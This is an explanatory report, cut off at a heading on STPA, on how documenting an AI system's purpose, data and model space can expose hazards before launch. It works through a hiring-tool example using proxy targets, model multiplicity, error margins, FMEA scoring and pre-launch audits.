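# Documenting an AI system's purpose, data and model space to find hazards before launch

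## What is written down, and what counts as a hazard

AI documentation is a team's written record of what an AI system is for, which data it learns from, how the team built it and how well it works. Most current AI systems use machine learning. Developers choose examples, a type of model and a measure of success, and a training procedure searches for a model that scores well on that measure. Because developers do not program the system's behaviour rule by rule, someone who reads the code will learn little about why the finished system treats one person differently from another.

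This is why people want to record the human choices around the model. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a guide from a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, starts from the premise that the learned part of a system is opaque by default, so openness about the data and the development process matters more. In *Learning by Design*, Enni and Assent (2021) add that developers design a model as well as train it, if indirectly, and that they often rely on professional hunches and leave their assumptions unrecorded.

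Much of this documentation is meant to make systems more transparent to users. It might also help a team find what is wrong with a system before anyone uses it. Judging whether it does requires a few terms from safety engineering.

### Hazard, harm and failure mode

*Hazard and Risk*, a guidance page from Ireland's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Authority, explains the basic idea with spilled water. Water on a floor is a hazard because anyone who crosses the room could slip. A barrier across the doorway lowers the risk, the likelihood that someone gets hurt, but the water is still there. If someone falls and breaks a wrist, the broken wrist is the harm. If the water came from a tap with a worn washer, the leaking washer is a failure mode, a specific way a part or step can go wrong.

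A hazard can arise without any part failing. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, describes a day when the car ferries of Washington state came to a standstill even though every part had worked as its makers intended. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, as parked cars do on a ferry. Nobody could drive the disabled cars ashore, so the ferries waited until enough tow trucks arrived.

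Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a system state, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. The designers must have some control over the state, so a release of radioactive material from a power plant qualifies, but a wind blowing towards the nearest town does not. It must also be a state the system never needs to be in. Flying too close to another aircraft is therefore a hazard, but flying is not, even though an aircraft in flight could crash. Following Leveson and Thomas, this report uses "hazard" to mean a state of the system that could lead to harm in some conditions, whether or not harm has occurred. The OECD's definition of an AI hazard, which *Name it to tame it* reproduces, is looser and includes events as well as circumstances. Defining a hazard as a state is more useful before launch, because a team can look for a state in a design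 that has never run.

The method can also cover unfair treatment and loss of privacy, though they fit it less obviously than physical injury does. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the guide for people who write international safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, which leaves out a rejected job application. But the method doesn't depend on that definition. Leveson and Thomas let stakeholders name whatever losses they find unacceptable, list a leak of sensitive information alongside loss of life, and use the same steps of modelling and analysis for safety, security and privacy. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on ethics assurance for AI, treats loss of fairness in the same way, with a hazard state being one in which a loss has not yet occurred but could. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, analysed a system that warns doctors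 of sepsis in premature infants. Their list of losses included both the death or injury of an infant and the loss of patient privacy.

For example, a company might build a tool that ranks job applications and marks down any gap in employment. This penalty is a hazard even before the tool has ranked anyone. The harm comes when a woman who took two years off with a child loses an interview she would otherwise have had. The cause may be a failure mode, such as software that misreads a missing date as a gap, or the model may be doing what its training rewarded.

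Everyone agrees that a plane crash is bad, but people dispute which outcomes of an AI system count as harms (Rismani and colleagues, 2024). *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026), which adapts hazard analysis to recruitment, allows for this in its severity scale, where the lowest level is for differences in treatment that are intentional and justified. For example, preferring applicants with a driving licence is reasonable for a delivery job but hard to defend for an accounting job. An analysis of ethical hazards therefore needs an argument, based on what the system is for, about which distinctions the task justifies and who gets to decide.

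### Purpose, data and model space

A purpose statement is a written account of what a system is for, who uses it, whom it affects, where it runs and which uses the team rules out. It has to be specific to be useful. Enni and Assent reject "detecting objects in images" as too vague to guide later choices, since it leaves open which objects, which images and why. They contrast it with a system that searches a particular supermarket chain's water-consumption data for anomalies, in order to find faults and save water. From that description, a developer can tell which anomalies matter. ISO/IEC also want designers to consider misuse that would result from readily predictable human behaviour, so a list of intended uses is not enough.

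A data record describes where the training and test data came from, who and what they cover, how people labelled them and what is missing. Labels deserve particular suspicion because they are often proxies, measurable quantities that the model predicts in place of what the team cares about. The ranking tool, for example, might learn from the ratings that managers gave to past employees. The company cares about ability, but a model that predicts the ratings perfectly will also reproduce the managers' prejudices.

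"Model space" has no settled definition in work on AI documentation. In statistics, *Supporting Bayesian modelling workflows with iterative filtering for multiverse analysis* (2024) describes a space of potentially infinitely many candidate models for a task, from which analysts consider a finite set. Machine-learning researchers study a related idea, model multiplicity, which *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) defines as the existence of many equally good models that differ in their predictions about individuals or in other properties. For example, two ranking tools can be equally accurate overall but disagree about whether to interview the same person. According to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), such disagreements can result from ordinary development decisions about the dataset, input features, class of model and settings. The random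 numbers used at the start of training can also cause them.

Model space here means the models a team could have built for the task, including those it rejected. They differ in type, training objective, inputs and settings, and in the tools and permissions the team grants them. An assistant that drafts emails and one that also sends them may run on the same trained model but have quite different hazards. Model space is broader than multiplicity, which covers only models that perform about equally well on a chosen measure. The model space also includes, for example, a ranking tool that is slightly less accurate but doesn't use applicants' dates of birth, and that tool may be the one to build. No team can list every possible model, so a record of the model space covers the options somebody seriously considered and the reasons for the choice.

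A description of the finished model gives its architecture, training data and test scores, but doesn't show whether a simpler model would have been enough, or whether anyone tried one. Enni and Assent propose eight design questions, from the objective to the evaluation, and want each answer justified. If a team chooses a type of model because it lacks the computing power for another, they want that reason recorded so that someone can reconsider the choice when more computing power becomes available. Recording an assumption also lets people test it. Developers expected image-recognition networks to build up objects from increasingly complex shapes, but experiments testing that assumption found that the networks relied on texture instead. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adds that if developers fail to anticipate the effects of early modelling choices, those choices may deny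 stakeholders the chance to evaluate the alternatives.

### The stages of development, and what "earlier" means

Development runs roughly through framing, data collection, training, integration, launch review and use, though teams loop back all the time.

During framing, the team decides what problem to solve and whether a model is a sensible way to solve it. Everything is still easy to change, including the decision to build anything. The company with the ranking tool could instead build software that only checks whether applications are complete. Partnership on AI says that much of the documentation can and should happen before anyone writes code, and compares it to a clinical trial, whose protocol is written before the first patient enrols.

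Before data collection begins, a team can easily change whom the data cover, what the labels mean and what the consent form permits. Afterwards, adding a missing group requires another round of collection, and it may be impossible to get consent that the team didn't originally request. In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) warn that data that are too narrow, too broad or unsuited to the system's function can create "unsolvable problems" unless the team catches them early.

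In training, the team fixes the type of model, its inputs and its objective. How easily the team can change these later depends on the model's size. A small ranking model may retrain in minutes, but a large general-purpose model, released without a single fixed application, can take months and a great deal of money. A company that builds on someone else's model inherits these decisions, though it can still easily change which model it uses, what instructions it gives the model and which data it connects. Partnership on AI also advises choosing the evaluation criteria before the model architecture, so that the architecture does not bias the criteria.

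Integration connects the model to other software and to people's work. At this stage the team can still decide the cut-off score, what recruiters see on screen, whether they can overrule the ranking, and what permissions the system has. Launch review follows, when the organisation decides internally whether it may release the system. By then most of the budget is spent and customers may have been given a release date. Warnings, restrictions on use and a smaller first release cost little, but new data or a new objective would delay the launch. Once the system is in use, the team can monitor, repair or withdraw it, but cannot restore the interviews that earlier applicants missed because of it.

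The remedies that are easiest to apply late in development are also the weaker ones. ISO/IEC rank design that removes a hazard above guards and protective devices, and both above information for users, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. A team that discovers at launch review that its tool penalises career breaks will be tempted to add a paragraph to the user manual instead of changing the design.

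None of the researchers cited here has measured how much more it costs to discover a hazard late. Leveson and Thomas write that flaws found late in development or in operation lead to costly rework. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, consider harms much harder and more expensive to mitigate once they have occurred. Broccia and colleagues discuss "fairness debt", the idea that neglected unfairness becomes harder and costlier to resolve. These are plausible assertions, though a small model that retrains in minutes is an exception. Enni and Assent observe that objectives often change while a team finds out what is feasible, so not every hazard can be found during framing.

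"Earlier" therefore makes most sense relative to the decision that creates the hazard. A team finds a hazard early if that decision is still easy to reverse. For a group missing from the data, this means before collection ends, while for a permission to send emails, the last week of integration may be early enough.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

A datasheet is a structured document that answers set questions about a dataset, from the reasons for creating it to its maintenance. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), who posted a first draft of *Datasheets for Datasets* in March 2018, borrowed the name from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet on its operating characteristics. They wrote for people who create datasets, to encourage them to reflect on what they are doing, and for people choosing whether to use a dataset. They recommend that creators read all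 the questions before collecting any data and answer them as the work proceeds. Their own examples were instead filled in for two well-known datasets that other people had made, and in the example published with the paper's final version, some answers are given as unknown.

Model cards followed in a January 2019 conference paper by Mitchell and colleagues. A model card is a short structured document on a trained model's intended use, test results and limits, chiefly for people deciding whether and how to use the model. *Tutorial* (2019), an overview of safe and reliable machine learning, describes the problem that both templates address, which is that people use models for unintended purposes, often because of poor reporting. Enni and Assent see model cards as documents about finished models, while Martelaro and colleagues count them, with datasheets, among the methods for the early stages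 of development. Both views can be right, because one team's finished model is often the starting point for another team's product.

System cards describe a whole AI product or a released model, including its safety tests and safeguards. Rismani and colleagues (2024) say system cards appeared because recent products combine several models with other software, so a card for any one model leaves out much of what users encounter. Developers normally publish a system card for customers, researchers and regulators at or near release, after they have made most design decisions.

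All three formats can inform outsiders, and *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) presents model documentation mainly as communication between developers and users. Helping its writers find problems is a separate purpose. Partnership on AI distinguishes documentation as an artifact, which people read, from documentation as a process, the steps people follow to produce it, and expects different benefits from each. One file can serve both purposes, but they require different contents. Buyers want settled facts, while a team looking for hazards needs to record its open questions, rejected options and internal disagreements, and publishing those may reveal trade secrets or help someone abuse the system. The two purposes also require different evidence, since an experiment could show that buyers understand a model better after reading its card without showing whether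 anyone noticed a hazard while writing it.

### The claim to test

Gebru and colleagues hoped that creators who read the questions in advance would flag potential issues early and even alter their process in response. Extending that hope from datasets to whole systems assumes three things: that writing down the purpose, the data and the model space exposes hazards the team would otherwise have missed, that it exposes them sooner, while the decisions behind them are still easy to reverse, and that someone then changes the design or stops the project.

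Any of these can fail while the others hold. A team may record a gap in its data that everyone already knew about. It may discover a serious hazard only in the week of the launch review. Or it may discover one during framing, describe it well and release the system anyway. A team that documents its work usually spends extra hours thinking about it, so it should be compared with a team that spends the same hours talking or testing and writes nothing down.

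## The theoretical case: how a written record could expose a hazard

A written record could expose a hazard mainly by letting people compare the system's purpose, data and model space. Different people may have set the goal, gathered the data and trained the model. Each may have done sensible work, but the hazard may lie in how the parts fit together, which nobody notices because nobody sees all of them.

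Suppose a large logistics company owns the tool that ranks job applications and wants it to sort applications for warehouse jobs into "interview" and "reject". The company has the applications of 50,000 people it hired over ten years, and the rating each person's shift manager gave them after a year. The team trains a model on 40,000 of these people to predict who got a good rating, then tests it on the other 10,000, where it is right 90% of the time. About one person in a hundred had been out of work for more than a year before joining the company.

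### Purpose against target

The team writes down its goal, which is to find people who will do the job well. Next to it, they write the target variable, which is the quantity the model predicts. Here, that is whether a shift manager rated the person "good" after a year. Then someone asks who could do well on one and badly on the other. A night worker whose manager works days may be excellent but get a middling rating because the manager hardly ever sees them.

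The rating is a proxy, and some gap between a proxy and the goal is almost unavoidable. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who defines a good employee by sales figures, which turns hiring into predicting sales. The people who could spot the problem also tend to know different parts of it. According to *FairTargetSim* (2024), which presents a simulator for exploring target choice in hiring, developers may take the target as given and worry about data quality and accuracy, while hiring managers don't understand what the choice implies or don't know that anyone made it. In the logistics company, the managers know how casually they give ratings, and the developers know that the model predicts ratings. Recording both facts next to each other in one document would show them to both groups.

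Testing the finished model is a poor substitute for the written comparison, because the test uses the same ratings. Suppose men and women do the job equally well, but managers give a good rating to 50% of the men and only 30% of the women. A model that reproduced every rating would show no errors for either sex, so a fairness test that compares error rates would find nothing wrong. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, warns that fairness criteria that depend on the target can be meaningless or misleading when the target itself is discriminatory, and that more data cannot fix a poor target. The written comparison needs neither a model nor a test set, so the team can make it during framing. Proxies have caused serious trouble in practice, for example when developers predicted patients' medical costs instead of their need for care.

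Writing the target down once is not enough, however, because targets change. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they had arrived at their targets. Most had worked with the data they had and adjusted the target as they went, rather than starting with a concept and then finding a way to measure it. One, who wanted to predict complications of diabetes, began with a cardiovascular outcome but found it hard to predict and switched to a measure of kidney function. That measure was so closely related to the biomarkers already in the data that it became unclear whether the model had found anything. The data scientist accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more in a clinical setting.

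Guerdan and colleagues also found that people were strict about predictive performance (one used a fixed cut-off) but flexible about whether the target measured the right thing. In several projects, people accepted a less suitable target so that the model could be simpler or more accurate. If the logistics company's team began with "still employed and performing well after two years" and ended with "rated good after one", the dated entries would show the change. Someone who saw only the final target would have no reason to suspect that the team had considered a better one.

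### Data against conditions of use

Comparing the data record with the purpose statement can expose a hazard that isn't apparent from the data record alone. For example, people with a long career break might make up only 1% of the data, while the company plans to use the tool in a campaign to recruit people returning to work and expects them to make up a tenth of applicants.

The difficulty is partly one of arithmetic. When a team measures an error rate p on n randomly chosen cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

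1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 test cases, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.09/10,000), or about 0.6 percentage points, so the team can put the overall error rate between 9.4% and 10.6%. But only 100 of the test cases are returners, and for them the margin is 1.96 × √(0.09/100), or about 6 points. If the tool makes ten errors on those 100 people, its true error rate for returners could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%.

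A team that looks only at the overall error rate could miss a much higher rate among returners. If the tool were wrong about 30% of returners, three times the rate for everyone else, the overall rate would rise from 10% to 10.2%, well inside the margin. Breaking the results down by group would probably catch a gap that large but would often miss a smaller one. If the true rate for returners were 15%, a sample of 100 returners would still contain ten errors or fewer about one time in ten.

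More testing on the same data won't help, because measuring the error rate for returners to within 2 percentage points would take roughly 860 of them, and the company has hired only about 500 in ten years. The team can therefore see from the written comparison, before training anything, that it won't know how well the tool performs on the people it most wants to reach. It can look for more returners' records elsewhere, have a person read their applications, or keep the tool out of the campaign.

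Real test sets have this problem too. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compared how accurately models classify skin conditions across different skin types. They had only 109 test images for one of the darker types, too few to measure performance reliably.

All 50,000 of the company's records are of people it hired. Rejected applicants never got a rating, so the model has learnt to tell good employees from mediocre ones only among people who had already passed an interview. The company now proposes to use it on everyone who applies. A data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed found the same flaw in a medical project. The model was meant to flag general-clinic patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well, but doctors had ordered the test only for patients who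 already looked ill. The team considered several fixes, found none that worked, and dropped the project.

This is about the closest the interviews come to showing that comparing data with conditions of use can stop a bad design. It is also a warning, because the data scientist noticed the flaw thanks to a personal interest in biostatistics, and the project otherwise had momentum and support. Routinely asking who is missing from the data and why would make such a discovery depend less on who is on the team. The interviews can't show whether a form would have worked as well as the data scientist's own judgment.

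### Choosing among models that look equally good

Measuring model multiplicity starts with a definition of "equally good". Let F be the model space, let L(f) be the loss of a model f, meaning how badly it does on the chosen measure, and let f* be the model with the lowest loss. The near-equally good models are all those f in F for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is a small margin. Researchers call this the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) treats the size of the margin as something that depends on the application. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, suggest making it wide enough that the set probably includes whichever model would do best in use. Since the logistics company knows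 its error rate only to within 0.6 points, it would be hard put to dismiss a model for being half a point worse.

How far can two models in this set disagree? Suppose models A and B are each right about 9,000 of the 10,000 test applications. There are only two possible answers, so the models agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, and this happens most often if they never make the same mistake:

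| | B is right | B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A is right** | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| **A is wrong** | 1,000 | 0 |

The models then give opposite answers on 2,000 applications, or 20%, although their scores are identical. If the models made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on 18%. Marx and colleagues prove that, in general, the rate at which a model in the set disagrees with the best one is at most twice the best model's error rate, plus the margin.

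The number of people affected can be larger with more than two models, because different models change the prediction for different people. In a dataset on criminal defendants, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model in the set gave a different prediction from the best model.

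Twenty per cent is the most that the models could disagree, and actual disagreement can be much lower. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending. Using data on more than 17,000 releases, they searched for simple scoring models with similar accuracy and found that these agreed with one another substantially more than in the worst case. The maximum also falls as models become more accurate. Two models that are 98% accurate can disagree on at most 4% of cases, and *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical tasks, found that higher-capacity models conflicted less because they were more accurate. In hiring, accuracy can improve only so far, because nobody can tell from an application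 exactly how a person will get on with a manager they haven't met.

Equally accurate models may disagree about individuals because they have learnt different things. That would be more serious than disagreement that was only noise, which might be tolerable. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out test data. They distinguish this from a structural problem, such as training only on people who were hired, which would give every model trained that way the same defect. With underspecification, the defect varies between models, and the usual test can't distinguish those models.

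In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained a hundred versions of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The versions differed only in the random numbers used in training, and their accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The researchers then gave them sentences in which "he" or "she" could refer either to someone identified by occupation or to another person, and measured how closely each version's choices followed the actual share of women in those occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The logistics company would need more than an accuracy score to know which of these versions it was getting.

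Systems built on large language models have the same problem with their prompts. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) defines "prompt multiplicity", where differently structured prompts are about equally accurate on average but lead a model to different answers on particular questions. So if the company's tool were a language model with written instructions, the instructions would be part of its model space. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote candidate profiles at set levels of competence and rendered each one as several résumés, with different wording and layout but the same evidence. Across six model set-ups, those that were better at identifying stronger candidates were not necessarily more stable when the presentation changed. A team that chose its screener only for its skill at identifying stronger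 candidates could therefore get one whose judgments shift with a résumé's wording or layout.

A team's record should include the reason for each design choice. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts these reasons into three kinds. Developers make some choices intentionally, to get a particular effect, such as using a simpler model so that people can follow its reasoning. They make others by convention, because everyone uses that model or setting. Some are arbitrary, like the random seed that fixes the random numbers used in training. Most real choices are a mixture. Conventional choices can create a hazard in hiring. An applicant whom one company's model rejects arbitrarily can apply elsewhere, but if every company adopts the same popular model, they may all reject the same person.

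If the entry under "why this model?" is "it scored 0.2 points higher", the team learns that it can choose on other grounds. It could look among models with similar scores for one that doesn't use the length of a career break. Such a search can find better models. Singh and Castillo found some that were more accurate than the one in use, had smaller differences in error rates between groups, and never raised a prisoner's score for making progress in rehabilitation.

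The team can also find out whom the choice affects. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* proposes a "conflict ratio", the share of near-equal models that give the minority decision for a given person. If 80 of 200 models would select an applicant for interview and 120 would not, the ratio is 0.4, and the tool has little basis for deciding either way. In a test on artificial data where the right answer was known, 200 models trained on random resamples of the data gave a good approximation, whereas varying only the settings and the seed badly underestimated the conflict. Training that many models takes a modest amount of computing if the model is small, but it may be impractical for a large one, and the team would then have to vary the prompt or compare a few suppliers' models.

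The people with high conflict ratios are unlikely to be random. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that predictions vary most near the decision boundary and that this variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups. The returners are obvious candidates for high conflict ratios because the training data includes so few of them.

A good reason for choosing a model rules out some alternatives, but the remaining models can still disagree about individual applicants. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) reports that adding more selection criteria does not resolve this multiplicity in deep-learning models. A borderline applicant will still get an interview because of a random seed. The record at least lets the company know this and decide whether a person should review such cases.

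### Hazards that appear only when the records are compared

Suppose the logistics company has written all three records and a reviewer reads them separately. The purpose statement includes the campaign for people returning to work, which is admirable. According to the data record, 1% of the training data come from people with a long career break, which is unsurprising in a company that has rarely hired them. The record of the model space describes an ordinary decision. The team tried the model with and without "months since last job" as an input, and kept the input because it raised accuracy by 0.3 points.

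Together, they describe a tool for recruiting returners that relies on the length of their career gaps, the fact about them it has had the least chance to learn from. It may have learnt that short gaps go with slightly worse ratings and extended the pattern to long ones. The comparison also suggests a remedy, because the team has already built a version without gap length and found it 0.3 points less accurate overall, which is half the test's margin of error. If the team had recorded only the model it chose, a reviewer could have raised the problem but would not have known how little accuracy would be lost by fixing it.

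In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven AI models write cover letters for the same candidates, fifty for each of ten jobs, and had nine models score the applications. The scorers agreed closely on which candidates were strong, but they also favoured letters by some models over letters by others for the same candidate. They consistently gave lower scores to letters by two small models, which represented what an applicant without a paid subscription might run on a laptop. In the most adverse pairing, where strong candidates used a disfavoured model and weaker candidates used a favoured one, about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates lost their places solely because of which model wrote their letters.

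That is an effect of moderate size in the worst case, and the preferences shrank a good deal once the scorers were also given the CV. The hazard depends on who applies, what they write with and which model does the scoring, so a team could describe any one of these accurately without noticing it. It also depends on the inputs. When the scorers were given only letters, Gemini 3.5 Flash's rankings depended most on which model had written the letter. With the CV added, its rankings depended on this least of the nine, and DeepSeek V3.2's depended on it most. A team that picked its model using only letters and added CVs during integration would have based its choice on evidence that no longer applied.

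For these cross-cutting hazards, writing also has its clearest advantage over talking. People in a good meeting can spot a bad proxy, but it is harder for them to work out in October why somebody kept an input in March, particularly if that person has since changed teams.

### How writing is supposed to change what people do

A mismatch on paper helps only if somebody notices it and acts. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) collects explanations of why documentation should lead people to do so. Working at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology-policy organisation in Washington, Winecoff and Bogen analysed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI and 22 studies with evidence about how people use such documents. They found four "theories of change", or explanations of how a document could lead to a better-governed system.

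People downstream can learn from documents how to use a system responsibly. A recruiter who reads that a hiring tool's training data came from warehouse staff may decide not to use it to hire accountants. This mostly helps after the design is finished, though a team that builds on someone else's data or model can learn of a mismatch before its own launch.

Documents may also help departments work together, which the comparison of purpose and target depends on. Winecoff and Bogen note that people often skim a document and then talk to whoever wrote it. The document is still useful if it improves that conversation. They also cite work on healthcare data in which machine-learning experts cared most about what the dataset contained, while healthcare experts looked at the diagnoses and how the data had been collected. Each group could therefore catch things the other would have missed.

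The theory most relevant to finding hazards before launch is that documenting a system prompts people to deliberate about its ethical effects and act on their conclusions. Readers could come across a fact that troubles them, or writers could have to answer a question they would not have asked themselves. For example, a developer who must answer "who could do the job well and still be rejected?" has to think about it at least briefly. Some researchers believe that even fairly superficial reflection of this kind can help. Others want a more demanding process in which the people affected help evaluate the design.

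Finally, documentation may improve development in general. A developer who has to justify a choice may choose more carefully, and a team that records its failures may save another team from repeating them. Auditors also need records, because they can't reconstruct the reasons for a decision by examining the finished system.

Winecoff and Bogen acknowledge that little evidence links documentation directly to better outcomes. Only eight of the 37 proposals included any evidence of how they worked in use, and most of the others offered a completed example as proof of concept. Some experiments have tested the deliberation theory, with mixed results. For now, it's best to treat all four theories as hypotheses. Two of them, deliberation and collaboration, would have to hold for documentation to expose hazards while the design can still change.

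### Objections

A record can contain only what its writers thought to include. If nobody at the logistics company has ever considered career breaks, the data record will have no line for them, and nobody will make the comparison with the campaign. Winecoff and Bogen cite evidence that practitioners often misunderstand how bias could arise in their work and so wrongly write that it isn't relevant. Some flaws are also hard to foresee, however carefully a team writes. One of the data scientists interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues built a tool to mark essays out of six and adopted the field's most prominent measure of accuracy. Working with the tool revealed a problem that the literature had not: the model almost never gave a six, and students who wanted a perfect score submitted the same essay thirty or more times.

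Comparing a system's users with its data is easier than listing hazards, because a team doesn't have to foresee any particular harm. To answer "which people will use this who are hardly in the data?", it can describe the applicants and the data, then look for differences. People outside the team can write the questions, and people with different training can read the answers. A team can also use the record to create tests. D'Amour and colleagues use the word "contract" for an explicit statement of how a model should behave, which a suitable test could prove false. "The same work history in a different layout gets the same decision" is a contract, and Chen and Xiao in effect tested it. A team could likewise have written that an excellent essay must be able to get a six, and checked. This approach will still miss hazards that none of the questions cover.

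General-purpose models pose a different difficulty for the first mechanism, which compares a purpose with a target. The developer of a large language model releases it for thousands of uses but trains it largely to predict text. Winecoff and Bogen add that developers far from the eventual use often fail to document its risks, and that a company using another organisation's model usually can't ask its developers what a sentence in the documentation means.

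The records should be attached to the product, with the underlying model documented separately, because the logistics company's screening tool has a single purpose and the language model does not. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, argue that readiness for use is a property of the whole configured system, including its screening rules, prompts and permissions. They gave four language models 210 résumés for 14 jobs and asked for judgements in six forms, including pass or fail, a numerical score, and a choice between two candidates. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did, and when a model compared two candidates, the order in which it saw them affected which one it picked. The company could not have worked out which of these forms to use from any document about the underlying model.

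Results for one job may not carry over to another, either. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, picked the better-qualified candidate in 96% of pairs, but that performance varied with the job and that models did worse when the candidates were similar. For most models, the majority of errors came from declining to choose too often, so it is also worth recording whether the company lets its tool abstain.

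This reply works for the company that builds the product, but less well for the developer of the general-purpose model, which can at best record the uses it expects and those it rules out. The company's data record also remains incomplete, because the company can describe its own test applications but probably not the text the supplier used to train the model. It can write "unknown", which is more useful than leaving the entry blank if someone treats the gap as a reason to test.

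A familiar objection to documentation is that people fill in forms without thinking. Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners short of time copy answers from documents about other systems and leave difficult questions blank. Many want to automate as much of the work as possible, but the reasons for a decision are hard to automate and crucial for judging potential harm. A thorough form can also do damage by making a team feel it has dealt with ethics. A team that knows which fairness figure the form requires can search among models that perform almost equally well for one that produces it. Ganesh and colleagues describe how such a model can satisfy a metric without being fair in any broader sense, sometimes without anyone intending it.

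Stricter forms may not help. One proposal is that data scientists should fix their target before they train anything, as some researchers register their hypotheses before running a study. Guerdan and colleagues object that the people they interviewed often reached a good target only by working with the data, and that a rule against changing it would have left them with a worse one. They suggest instead that teams set minimum standards for validity as well as accuracy at the start, change the target as often as they like within those standards, and stop the project if it can't meet them.

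The same approach suits the other records. A team could leave its choice of model open but commit in advance to reporting how many models it tried and how it picked one, which would make a convenient fairness score easier to question. Questions that require numbers from the project are also harder to answer by rote than "Have you considered bias?", which a developer can answer with a yes. One example is "How many returners are in the test set, and how many do you expect to apply?" A developer who writes down 100 and "a tenth of all applicants" has already done most of the thinking needed to judge whether the test set includes enough returners.

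## Hazard analyses of particular AI systems

The comparisons in the hiring example worked because somebody knew which questions to ask. Safety engineers have procedures for generating such questions, and researchers have tried two of them on AI. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), used since the 1940s, engineers go through the parts of a system or the steps of a process and ask how each could go wrong. In System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of work by Nancy Leveson in the early 2000s, they start with the losses people want to avoid and work back to the decisions that could cause them. Both methods depend on facts that a team may not have written down.

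### FMEA

The analyst first lists what the system has to do. The hiring tool has to read dates from an application, calculate the months since the applicant's last job, score the application and sort it into "interview" or "reject". The analyst then lists failure modes for each step. A step might not work at all, work only partly, do too much or do something nobody intended.

For example, one step calculates the months since an applicant's last job. The software might count from the date the job ended or, if that date is blank, from the date the job began. People who are still employed often leave the end date blank, so an applicant who has spent six years in her current job would then look as if she had been out of work for six years.

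The analyst next describes the effect and scores its severity from 1 to 10. The applicant loses an interview and will probably never find out why, so say 7. The cause is the rule for blank dates, and since many applicants leave the date blank, the score for occurrence is 6. The last score is for detection, and it runs the other way, so that 10 means almost nobody would notice. Recruiters never see rejected applications, which suggests an 8. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number:

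7 × 6 × 8 = 336

The maximum total is 1,000. The team then looks for a remedy and scores the failure again. A box marked "I still work here" might reduce occurrence to 2 and the total to 112. Dropping the career gap as an input would stop the error from affecting anyone's score. The team knows this is feasible because its record of the model space includes a version without that input.

Each score depends on documented facts. The analyst needs the purpose statement to score severity, because the same error matters much less if a recruiter reads every application. Scoring occurrence requires the data record, which shows how many of the 50,000 applications have a blank end date. Scoring detection requires the tool's settings and permissions, including what it displays to recruiters. An analyst without these facts has to guess. If occurrence could be anything from 2 to 8, the risk priority number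 could be anything from 112 to 448, and the failure could belong near the bottom of the team's list or near the top.

### An audit before launch

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), researchers at Google and Partnership on AI, made an early attempt to connect this kind of analysis with AI documentation. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* proposed that a dedicated team of employees audit a system while their colleagues are still developing it. The auditors would check the system against the organisation's declared principles and produce documents at every stage that together form the audit report. Their findings could lead the company to abandon the product.

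Raji and colleagues modelled their audit scheme partly on the regulation of medical devices. US law requires device makers to keep a design history file, which includes a hazard analysis that they update as they discover new risks. The controls on a device depend on its intended use, so a deep brain implant gets far more scrutiny than a tongue depressor. Similarly, Raji and colleagues note that the same algorithm might identify cats or tumours, with very different risks. For their failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), auditors collect known problems with the datasets and models from technical documentation, published research and interviews, and then work out how the product could fail.

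Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models, which companies usually keep from outsiders, but they work for the company whose launch they might delay. In 2020 it was unclear whether the scheme would find ethical hazards, since Raji and colleagues knew of nobody who had used FMEA to examine ethical risks in production-scale AI. They based their case on other industries, above all aviation, which has about one commercial accident per two million flights. Audits contributed to that record, but so did decades of work by manufacturers, airlines and regulators, so it doesn't show how much an audit alone would do for AI.

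### STPA

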